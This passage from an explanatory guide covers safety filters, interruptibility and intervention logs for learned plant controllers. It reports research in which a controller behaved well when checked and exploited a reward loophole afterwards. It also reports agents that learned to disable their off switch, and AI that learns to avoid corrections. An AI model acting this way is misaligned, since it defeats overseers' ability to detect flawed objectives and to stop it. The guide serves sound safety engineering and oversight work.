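| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked turns | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked turns | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 172 more games than the agent trained with the strict shield and no penalty. When tested with a shield, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a range small enough to be due to chance. Someone who tested them only with the shield would have found them about equally good and might have picked the one with 925 wins, which won only 741 without the shield.

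The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions from the games it lost. The other agents did not experience the consequences of dangerous turns because the shield blocked those turns. Penalties for blocked turns only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were harder to learn from because they applied to turns that might cause a collision several moves later.

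This doesn't mean a reactor's AI should learn by having accidents. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in operation, and the same is true of a reactor's AI.

### Charging the AI for corrections

A penalty can also depend on the size of the correction. If the valve opening is a number from 0 to 1, the penalty could be 50 times the square of the correction, subtracted from the AI's score. At 95°C, where the shield requires an opening of 0.6, the AI would lose 18 points for proposing 0, 8 points for proposing 0.2, and 0.5 points for proposing 0.5. This would give the AI a reason to propose openings that the shield accepts.

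Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested such penalties on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. It could earn up to 250 points per flight for staying close to the path. The path extended slightly beyond the area where the drone was allowed to fly, so the reward conflicted with the limits. The table gives average scores with no penalties deducted.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
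|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller trained with the lightest penalty did better than the one trained without a filter when the filter was on, but scored almost nothing when it was off. On average, a penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on the filter, although scores varied far more with the filter off. Even the controllers trained with the heaviest penalty broke some limits without the filter, so a good score without it did not mean that the drone was safe.

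The study still gives good reason to train with a filter. The drones trained this way broke limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for the one trained with neither filter nor penalty. They also scored as well or better with the filter on.

But penalties for corrections don't fix a flawed objective within the filter's limits. The reactor's AI would learn which valve openings the filter accepts and hold the temperature just below 95°C, where it would still wear out the catalyst. The number of corrections would fall towards zero, which the owners could easily mistake for evidence that the AI now had the right objective.

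### Removing a shield gradually

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried to make agents less dependent on a shield by removing it in stages. The agents learned six small tasks with incomplete information, such as guiding a rover past an obstacle before its battery ran out. They practiced with a shield for 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The researchers counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes, at most one per episode, and averaged the counts over the six tasks.

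| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually worked far better than switching it off suddenly. Even the sudden switch-off led to fewer violations than training without a shield, which seems to contradict the snake results. The results probably differ because Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was off, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training. In four of the six tasks, the reward also included a large penalty for the accidents the shield had been preventing, so the agents could learn from their first mistakes.

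Gradual removal would therefore teach the reactor's AI to avoid only what its reward penalises. If a trip stops production and lowers the score, the AI could learn to stay below 100°C, but not to protect the catalyst, because wear does not affect its score. The method also suits a simulator better than a live plant, where engineers would have to let some dangerous actions through on purpose.

### A proof that filtering need not reduce performance

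Many researchers have assumed that a filter makes a learned controller perform worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this is not inevitable. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the AI proposes action a in state s. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

φ(s, a) is always safe, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

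Here an action is safe if it keeps the plant in the recoverable set of the best possible fallback controller. The AI earns the reward for the executed action:

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

A perfect filter lets only safe actions through, whatever the AI proposes, so the AI can't earn more reward than the best safe controller. The filter also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe controller earns as much with the filter as without it. The highest reward achievable behind the filter is therefore the reward of the best safe controller. An algorithm that would find the best controller for an ordinary task will also find the best one behind the filter.

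The proof assumes that the plant and the filter do not change over time and that training starts in a safe state. Real filters only approximate a perfect filter, but experiments with a simulated car gave similar results. With a filter that simulated each action's consequences, the car had no safety violations during training in either of two tasks, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of two standard methods without a filter.

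This convincingly answers the worry that filters necessarily harm learning. It is also consistent with the snake and drone results, because the proof requires the same filter in operation as in training, and those agents did badly only after the researchers removed the filter.

The proof, however, takes the reward r as given. If r omits catalyst wear, the safe controller that scores highest on r runs the reactor at 95°C, and by the theorem the filter will not stop the AI from learning to do so. An overcautious filter that kept the reactor below 85°C would not meet the theorem's conditions, but it would reduce catalyst wear.

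The proof also covers only executed actions. At 95°C, proposals of 0% and 60% both lead to an opening of 60%, so if 60% is the best safe action, both proposals count as optimal. An AI could therefore reach the theoretical optimum while always proposing to shut the valve at that temperature.

### Learners that are biased by interruptions

Hand-backs and operator stops can also change what an AI learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, its average reward for outdoor work is only about 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

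They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates future reward. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, each keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′

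Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually came next

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning's update is calculated as if the agent will choose the best action next, even if someone has just taken control away from it. Sarsa's update uses the action actually taken next, including one imposed by an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

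Suppose the reactor's AI has no temperature limit of its own, and at 95°C the plant hands control back to the fallback controller, which cools the reactor to 80°C, where the score is only 88. A Sarsa learner includes this loss in its estimates and learns to stop just short of 95°C. A Q-learning AI could keep aiming for 97°C, where its score would be 108, and the plant would keep handing back control.

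Leaving interrupted periods out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong note. In the reactor, the missing records would come mainly from periods when the AI had just pushed the temperature too high.

Their results assume that the designers have chosen a correct reward. The warehouse robot should go outside, so it should ignore the shutdowns when it learns. If the reward is flawed, a learner that ignores interruptions keeps pursuing the wrong goal, but the flaw also stays visible.

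*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) demonstrates this in a small experiment. An agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and the reward had a loophole in both. Doing the task as intended earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while using the loophole earned 1 and 3. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would use the loophole there, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent lost 3 points.

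| Learner | Where it worked | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and a modified Sarsa | Reality | Loophole | Tried the loophole | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Loophole | Not attempted | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest work | Loophole | 3 |

Evolution strategies randomly vary whole controllers and favour those that earn the most reward. Here they produced a controller that behaved well when checked and cheated afterwards. Every learner learned this behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

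Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because they make the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution-strategies controller would have had a perfect record with the same supervisor. Pre-deployment tests in a simulator could have a similar weakness if engineers kept adjusting controllers until one passed.

Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's reaction to corrections depends on whether it estimates future reward using the actions the AI would choose or the actions imposed on it. Earlier researchers had suggested that algorithms react to corrections when they learn only about the policy they are currently following, as Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt's modified Sarsa also learns this way, but it ignores corrections.

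Ignoring corrections has a drawback, however. In another of their tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it because they ignored the change to their later actions. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they learned to disable their off switch. In a plant, an algorithm that ignores the filter's corrections might also ignore a sticking valve, since both make the executed action differ from the proposed one.

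The proofs also cover a narrower case than a real plant, because they apply only to small problems in which the learner can store a separate value for every state and action. They require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail during learning, with a probability that shrinks over time. No plant owner could accept a hand-back designed to fail some of the time.

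An AI may also accept interruptions for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models from 2025 into simple grid worlds, including one that tested whether they would avoid an interruption. One model earned about the maximum on the hidden safety score, but only because it mistook the letter marking the interruption square for an item to collect, as its written reasoning showed. It walked onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked the item up. Its score therefore doesn't show how it would react to an interruption that it recognised.

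### Trust in the safety layer

People can overlook an error because they believe a safety layer would have prevented it. In December 1985, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin during treatment with a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The staff considered the trays that shape the beam and a reaction to chemotherapy as possible causes, and they X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL, the manufacturer, told them that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage.

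The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had recently added safety devices to the machine and claimed that they had improved its safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. The staff recognised the injury as an overdose only about a year later, after a second patient was hurt. Unlike the Therac-20's circuits, the new devices had not prevented the overdose, but the staff's confidence in them had hidden it.

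Frequent harmless interventions can have a similar effect. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler was used to the machine often stopping or delaying treatment, which had previously caused only inconvenience. When it stopped during the first overdose, the screen showed an unexplained error message and a low-priority pause. She pressed the key to continue, as she normally did, and the patient felt a second shock. The reactor's operators could develop the same habit if the filter corrected the AI dozens of times a day without visible consequence.

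Evidence that this happens with AI controllers is much weaker. Staff at the ENEOS plant told Yokogawa that they had "no worries at all" about letting the AI control the plant, adding that the plant had safety instrumentation and that they could stop the AI and return to normal control. When asked how confident they were in the AI itself, they rated its reliability at 100%.

These remarks come from a customer story on the supplier's website, which is unlikely to include serious doubts. The AI had also been running for a long time by then, so much of the staff's confidence may have come from experience. But they did give the safety equipment as a reason for not worrying. Because the equipment limits the damage from a bad action, it is a sensible reason to allow a trial, but it is no evidence that the AI has the right objective.

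The early calls from operators who wanted to stop the AI were a useful check because they drew attention to valve movements that people did not understand. According to Yokogawa, the operators are now comfortable leaving the AI in control. If they stop questioning unusual movements because they trust the safety equipment, the plant loses that check.

The reactor's owners could make the same mistake as the staff in Yakima. If the catalyst wore out early, they might first suspect a bad batch from the supplier, because the temperature had never passed its limit and every safety layer had worked.

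## What can the record of interventions reveal?

If the reactor's catalyst wore out early, a record of the AI's proposals would help the owners more than the temperature chart. Suppose the AI relies on the action filter to enforce the 95°C limit. Every minute it proposes a valve opening of 30%, which would let the reactor settle at 97°C. The filter raises the opening to 34%, which holds the reactor at 95°C. The chart shows a steady temperature at the limit, but the record shows that the filter corrected the AI 1,440 times a day, always towards more cooling.

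### What to log

A few lines of such a log might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Time | Temperature | Proposed | Executed | Correction | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 95.0°C | 30% | 34% | +4 | Action filter | Forecast of 97°C |
| 10:01 | 95.0°C | 30% | 34% | +4 | Action filter | Forecast of 97°C |
| 10:02 | 95.8°C | 30% | 100% | +70 | Fallback controller | Limit exceeded |

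The size of the corrections matters as well as their number. The AI with the misplaced decimal point in its coolant price would produce almost the same temperature chart, but it would propose 0%, so each correction would be 34 points instead of 4.

Engineers have to store the AI's proposals deliberately, because learning software may not keep them. Shithil and Liu's robot, for example, learns from the executed actions. If the AI has limits of its own, the log should also include the best-scoring action that those limits ruled out. Otherwise, if the AI discards the 30% opening internally, the log will not show that the AI preferred it.

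The log also needs to include the limit in force at that moment, which is not always fixed. At the chiller plants, Luo and colleagues used a temperature limit that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some that the facility managers could change. To reconstruct a decision later, engineers need those six values, the AI's forecast, the controller version and the plant's recent history, including earlier actions that had not yet taken effect.

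The log should also record how long each controller was in charge and when any layer was switched off. A week without a trip is little evidence about the AI if the fallback controller ran the plant for most of it.

*Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) describes the variety of data sources as a major challenge even for conventional safety systems. Failures, shutdowns and overrides end up in different databases. An AI controller adds at least one more, and all of them must share a clock so that engineers can match a proposal from the AI with the trip that followed a minute later.

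### Comparing real demands with the design

Process plants already keep a shorter record of this kind. *Are your SIS Performance Assumptions Realistic?*, by exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says that IEC 61511 requires owners to periodically compare a safety function's actual performance with its designers' assumptions, including the demand rate. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that the second edition of the standard put more emphasis on operating data, including data on demands. The second edition also made periodic safety assessments mandatory after start-up and required owners to define how long a safety system may stay bypassed.

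The comparison matters because nobody can check the demand rate before the plant runs. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from exida, calculates that if real demands exceed the assumed rate, accidents can be nearly ten times as frequent as the owner tolerates, even though the safety function meets its nominal design criteria. The reactor has this problem when its AI raises demands from 0.1 to 2 a year.

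*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) shows how quickly the requirements tighten. In its example, a safety function opens a valve that releases excess gas to a flare, with a mechanical device as backup. The tolerable accident frequency is the same throughout the table.

| Demands a year | Highest acceptable failure probability | Tests needed a year |
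|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 36 |

Testing many times a year is impractical and wears out the equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues therefore suggest also giving credit for successful responses to real demands, which requires a record of how the equipment responded each time. They also point out that once demands exceed one a year, IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to keep working despite one hardware fault. If the log records two demands a year, the reactor's owners may therefore have to install a second thermometer and a second shutdown valve.

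Lundteigen excludes activations caused by faults in the safety system itself, so a trip caused by a broken thermometer would not count towards the reactor's demand rate. The owners still need to record the trip, because it stops production and may cause a rough shutdown.

### Demands as early warnings

The oil and chemical industries also use demands on safety systems as warnings. *Recommended Practice 754*, the American Petroleum Institute's guide for refineries and petrochemical plants, sorts safety indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at each site. CCPS, the process-safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the same tiers in its 2022 guide. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of hazardous material and their consequences. Tier 3 counts near misses, which include these demands and readings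 outside the operating limits.

API lists Tier 3 among leading indicators, which give warning before an accident. CCPS notes that a near miss has usually already happened, so one could call it a lagging indicator, but that many companies use near misses as a substitute for leading indicators.

CCPS also separates demands that the safety system met from demands during which some part of it failed without serious consequences. For the reactor, a clean trip at 100°C would mainly raise questions about the AI. If the shutdown valve stuck halfway during the trip, that would also raise questions about the interlock and be a reason to stop at once.

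An action filter fits poorly into this scheme. If it works, the reactor never exceeds 95°C and never trips, so the filter could make thousands of corrections while the Tier 3 count stays at zero. CCPS allows companies to add indicators meaningful for their own operations, and owners of an AI-controlled plant should add filter corrections and hand-backs.

The reactor's 1,440 corrections a day, however, are one continuing condition, and reporting them as 1,440 near misses would make other events hard to find. CCPS similarly counts several thin spots found in the wall of one vessel during an inspection as a single event. For the filter, engineers could count a new episode whenever corrections resume after an hour without any, and record how long each episode lasts.

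CCPS warns that near-miss reports often rise when a company starts a reporting programme, which can be a good sign because people are paying more attention. That explanation does not apply to an automatic log of interventions, so a rise in its count means that the AI, the plant, the sensors or the limits have changed.

### Four causes of an intervention

An intervention can have a harmless or a serious cause. The limit may be tighter than the plant needs, a sensor or model may be wrong, the AI may have found a sound strategy that the limit's designer did not foresee, or the AI may be pursuing a flawed objective.

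| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit too tight | Corrections at one limit, which the old controller also crosses | Run the old controller's past actions through the filter |
| Sensor or model error | A sudden start, often after maintenance or a change of raw material | Compare with an independent sensor, and forecasts with readings |
| Unforeseen sound strategy | Corrections mainly in certain conditions, on settings the old controller kept constant | Replay the blocked actions and find that nothing of value gets worse |
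| Flawed objective | Corrections in the same direction, even when nothing disturbs the plant | Replay the blocked actions and find that the score rises while something of value gets worse |

The patterns suggest a cause but don't establish it. A filter that enforces an upper temperature limit can only add cooling, so all its corrections go in the same direction whatever the cause. Their persistence in calm conditions is more informative. A batch of warm feed might cause 20 corrections in an hour and then none for a week, whereas the AI that steers toward 97°C causes one every minute.

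Even steady corrections can occur when the AI is not at fault. If the thermometer read 3°C high, the filter could hold the reactor at a true 92°C and correct the AI all day. An overly strict limit or a sound strategy could produce the same log, because a controller with the right objective also settles at a limit when the best operating point lies beyond it.

### Checking the sensors and the limit

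Engineers should check the sensors first, because a false reading would spoil every later test. For the reactor, they can do this quickly by comparing its thermometer with the interlock's separate one. If both read 95°C, engineers can then compare the filter's forecasts with what happened after the actions it allowed. If the forecasts are consistently 2°C too high, the filter, not the AI, needs correcting.

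The dates of interventions help too. At the chiller plants, dirt and mineral deposits reduced the chillers' performance over months or years, and cleaning restored it immediately, so a model trained before a cleaning would be wrong the day after. Luo and colleagues also found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. Such a mismatch can make a limit apply almost always or almost never. For example, a limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit would hardly ever restrict chilled water measured in Celsius.

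Luo and colleagues had a lot of trouble with overly tight limits. The software sometimes produced no action, and the team found that successive rounds of filtering had removed every candidate. They identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

The reactor could have the same problem. If one rule required a valve opening of at least 50% to limit the temperature, and another allowed at most 45% to save coolant on hot days, no opening would satisfy both. Control would return to the PID loop, although the AI had done nothing wrong. In a log that recorded only the return to PID control, this would look like an AI error.

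The team also regularly compared the AI's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times they found that the old controller had taken an action that the AI would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed the constraints. These constraints were part of the AI's own optimisation, so they would not have appeared in a log of outside interventions.

This comparison is good evidence that a limit is tighter than past practice, but it doesn't prove that past practice was safe. The old controller may have crossed the limit for ten minutes at a time, while the AI would stay beyond it for months. Before relaxing a limit, engineers need to know what it protects and how long the equipment can tolerate the new value.

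### Replaying blocked actions

Engineers can replay the blocked actions in a simulator to tell whether they reflect a sound strategy or a flawed objective. They start from the recorded state of the plant, let the AI act without the filter, and score the result on measures outside its objective. The replay has to last long enough for the effects to appear, since one minute at a 30% opening would barely change the reactor's temperature, let alone its catalyst.

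The table compares the settled states, in units of money per hour.

| | Old operating point | Executed action | Blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opening | 60% | 34% | 30% |
| Temperature | 80°C | 95°C | 97°C |
| AI's score | 88 | 106 | 108 |
| Catalyst wear | 20 | 57 | 65 |
| Worth to owners | 68 | 49 | 43 |

The blocked action scores 2 units more than the executed one but is worth 6 units less, which is the sign of a flawed objective. The comparison includes the old operating point to show that the executed action also loses value. Without that column, the owners might conclude that the filter had solved the problem.

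Replaying a sound strategy would give a different result. At the chiller plants, the old controller used a constant target temperature for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The AI often chose colder water, so the towers used more power but the chillers used less. Luo and colleagues compared periods with similar weather and load, and found that the lower settings were associated with lower total power use. A filter that limited the towers to their usual power would have repeatedly blocked this strategy. A replay would have shown total power use falling, and engineers could then have checked whether the towers wore out faster.

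The test works only if someone measures the right things. If a simulator doesn't model catalyst wear, the blocked action would look like a harmless improvement. The owners should score replays on a broad set of measures, including maintenance costs, spare parts, inspection results, product quality and emissions, and people outside the AI project should help choose them. The owners should also track these measures in the real plant and compare them with periods under the old controller.

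Engineers at many plants cannot run such replays. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, and the Darmstadt heating trial showed how misleading a seemingly accurate simulator could be. Engineers can instead run a planned experiment on the plant itself. For the reactor, they could hold 90°C for a week, then 80°C for a week, and measure the catalyst wear after each. Looking for the flaw below the present limit is safer than looking above it, and wear at 90°C is already twice that at 80°C.

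### How much an empty log proves

A log without any demands looks reassuring, but it rules out only very high rates. By the earlier calculation, which assumes a constant rate, 35 days without a demand leave up to about 31 a year plausible. To show that demands occur less than once a year, the AI would have to run for about three years without one. Each demand during that time lengthens the wait:

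| Demands so far | Years to show fewer than 1 a year | Years to show fewer than 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 31 |

These are years under AI control, so if the AI and the old controller alternated daily, as at the chiller plants, three years of experience would take six years to collect. Thirty-two identical reactors could provide three years of experience in 35 days if they all ran the same version of the controller in comparable conditions.

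The assumption of a constant rate is often wrong. If the reactor's upsets came mostly from warm cooling water in summer, a 35-day trial in winter would provide no evidence about them. The rate can also change as the AI learns, since each update may remove an old fault or introduce a new one.

A single demand is much more informative than none. The reactor's owners can tolerate 0.2 demands a year, and at that rate the chance of one or more in 35 days is 1.9%. At 2 a year, the chance is 17%, about nine times higher. One demand in a short trial is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is too high, though it could still be bad luck.

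Hauge and Lundteigen compare the recorded number of hidden equipment failures with the expected number. A plant with 500 smoke detectors, each with a failure rate of one per million hours, should find about four failures a year. If it finds more, the owner looks for the cause and considers more frequent tests. If it finds about four, that is acceptable, but the owner should still consider removing the causes. If it finds fewer, less frequent tests may be justified.

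The last step would be a mistake for a single AI controller. When a plant expects four failures, the chance of finding none is only about 2%, so finding none is evidence that the true rate is lower. The reactor's owners would expect 0.02 demands in 35 days at the tolerable rate and 0.2 at ten times that rate. Finding none is likely in both cases, so it would not justify relaxing anything. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind these guidelines, has since updated them in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023). According to Lundteigen and Kvam (2025), the newer method includes following up the demand rate.

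### Learning from smaller events

Hand-backs happen more often than trips, but counting them alone does little to help owners learn sooner. Suppose the reactor exceeded 95°C twelve times in 35 days, a rate of 125 a year, and never reached 100°C. Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the share of hand-backs that end in a trip could still be as high as 22%, or about 28 trips a year. This is only slightly lower than the limit of 31 that the trip record already gave.

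The peak temperatures contain more information. If the twelve peaks were on average 0.8°C above the limit, and the excesses followed an exponential distribution, the chance that a given excess would reach 5°C would be e^(−5/0.8), or about 0.2%, which implies roughly 0.24 trips a year. But an average of 1.0°C, which twelve peaks cannot rule out, would give 0.84 a year.

This estimate also assumes that trips have the same causes as the small excesses. A stuck cooling valve could take the reactor to 100°C without any smaller excesses beforehand. The method is useful for spotting a worsening trend, but too unreliable to replace the years of experience in the table.

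### When interventions become rare

A fall in the number of interventions could mean that the AI is controlling the plant well. It could also mean that the limits are so loose that almost anything passes, or that the AI has learned where they lie. Suppose the reactor's AI loses points for every correction. After a month its log might have changed like this:

| | Week 1 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proposal | 30% | 34% |
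| Corrections a day | 1,440 | 0 |
| Temperature | 95°C | 95°C |
| Wear (units an hour) | 57 | 57 |

The distance between the AI's proposals and the 95°C limit is a better measure than the number of interventions. If the AI had become better for the owners, its proposals would have moved away from the limit, but it proposes the smallest opening that the filter accepts.

Engineers can detect loose limits by applying stricter ones to the stored log, without changing anything at the plant. For each action the AI proposed, they calculate what the filter would have done with a limit of 90°C. If it would have changed nearly every action, the log shows zero interventions because of where the limit was set. If even an 85°C limit would have changed nothing, the AI has been operating well below the actual limit.

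The owners can also lower the real limit to 93°C for a few days. If the temperature drops to 93°C and stays there, the limit determines where the AI runs the plant. The owners are then relying on the limit to choose the operating point, so they need to find out what drawbacks that point has. This result does not prove that the objective is flawed, since the same would happen if hotter operation were truly better.

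A log with no interventions can also result from broken logging or a disabled filter. Engineers can check for this by sending the filter a few clearly unacceptable proposals while its output is disconnected from the valve. If the log doesn't show them as blocked, its count of zero interventions is meaningless.

### When to widen a limit and when to stop

The owners should write down the conditions for both decisions before the trial, because people who like the savings can explain away almost any single event. The blown fuses of the Therac-20 in Chicago were also interventions, and for a long time nobody traced them to the software. Jang and colleagues offer a formal rule for approving a controller before it runs, but a trial also needs rules that apply while the controller is running.

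Few interventions are not enough to justify a wider limit. Before raising the reactor's limit from, say, 85°C to 88°C, the owners should be able to confirm that:

- Engineers have traced every recurring group of interventions to a cause, and none of the causes is a flawed objective or an unrepaired fault.
- Replays or planned experiments at 88°C show no unacceptable loss on measures outside the AI's objective, and an inspection has found the catalyst and the vessel in the expected condition.
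- The fallback controller has recovered the reactor from 88°C in practice.
- The accident frequency is still tolerable when engineers recalculate it with a cautious demand rate for the higher temperature.

The change then needs a formal review. Hauge and Lundteigen note that operating outside the design conditions, for example at a higher process temperature, can be a reason to modify the safety system. The owners should widen one limit at a time, in small steps, and restart the count of event-free time after each step, because months without a demand at 85°C provide little evidence about operation at 88°C.

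Events that should end AI control immediately, whatever the savings, include a safety layer failing when it was needed, the filter letting a dangerous action through, and a temperature exceeding the filter's worst-case forecast. A single genuine demand on the interlock should also suspend a short trial until engineers have explained it, because a demand in so short a time would be very unlikely at the tolerable rate. The AI should also hand back control if the log stops recording, because nobody can review what it does after that.

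Other signs are less urgent. If the fallback controller runs the plant a third of the time, the trial may be safe but is no longer a good test of the AI. If corrections at 95°C are continuous, the owners should do the sensor checks and the replay within days, and can lower the limit to 85°C in the meantime to reduce the wear.

Once the replay has shown that running the reactor hotter scores more but is worth less, the owners should stop the trial and add catalyst wear to the objective. They can then use the log to check whether the change worked. With the figures above, the AI should return to about 80°C on its own, and the corrections should stop because its proposals are far from the limit. If it still runs the reactor at the limit, the objective probably still omits or undervalues something.
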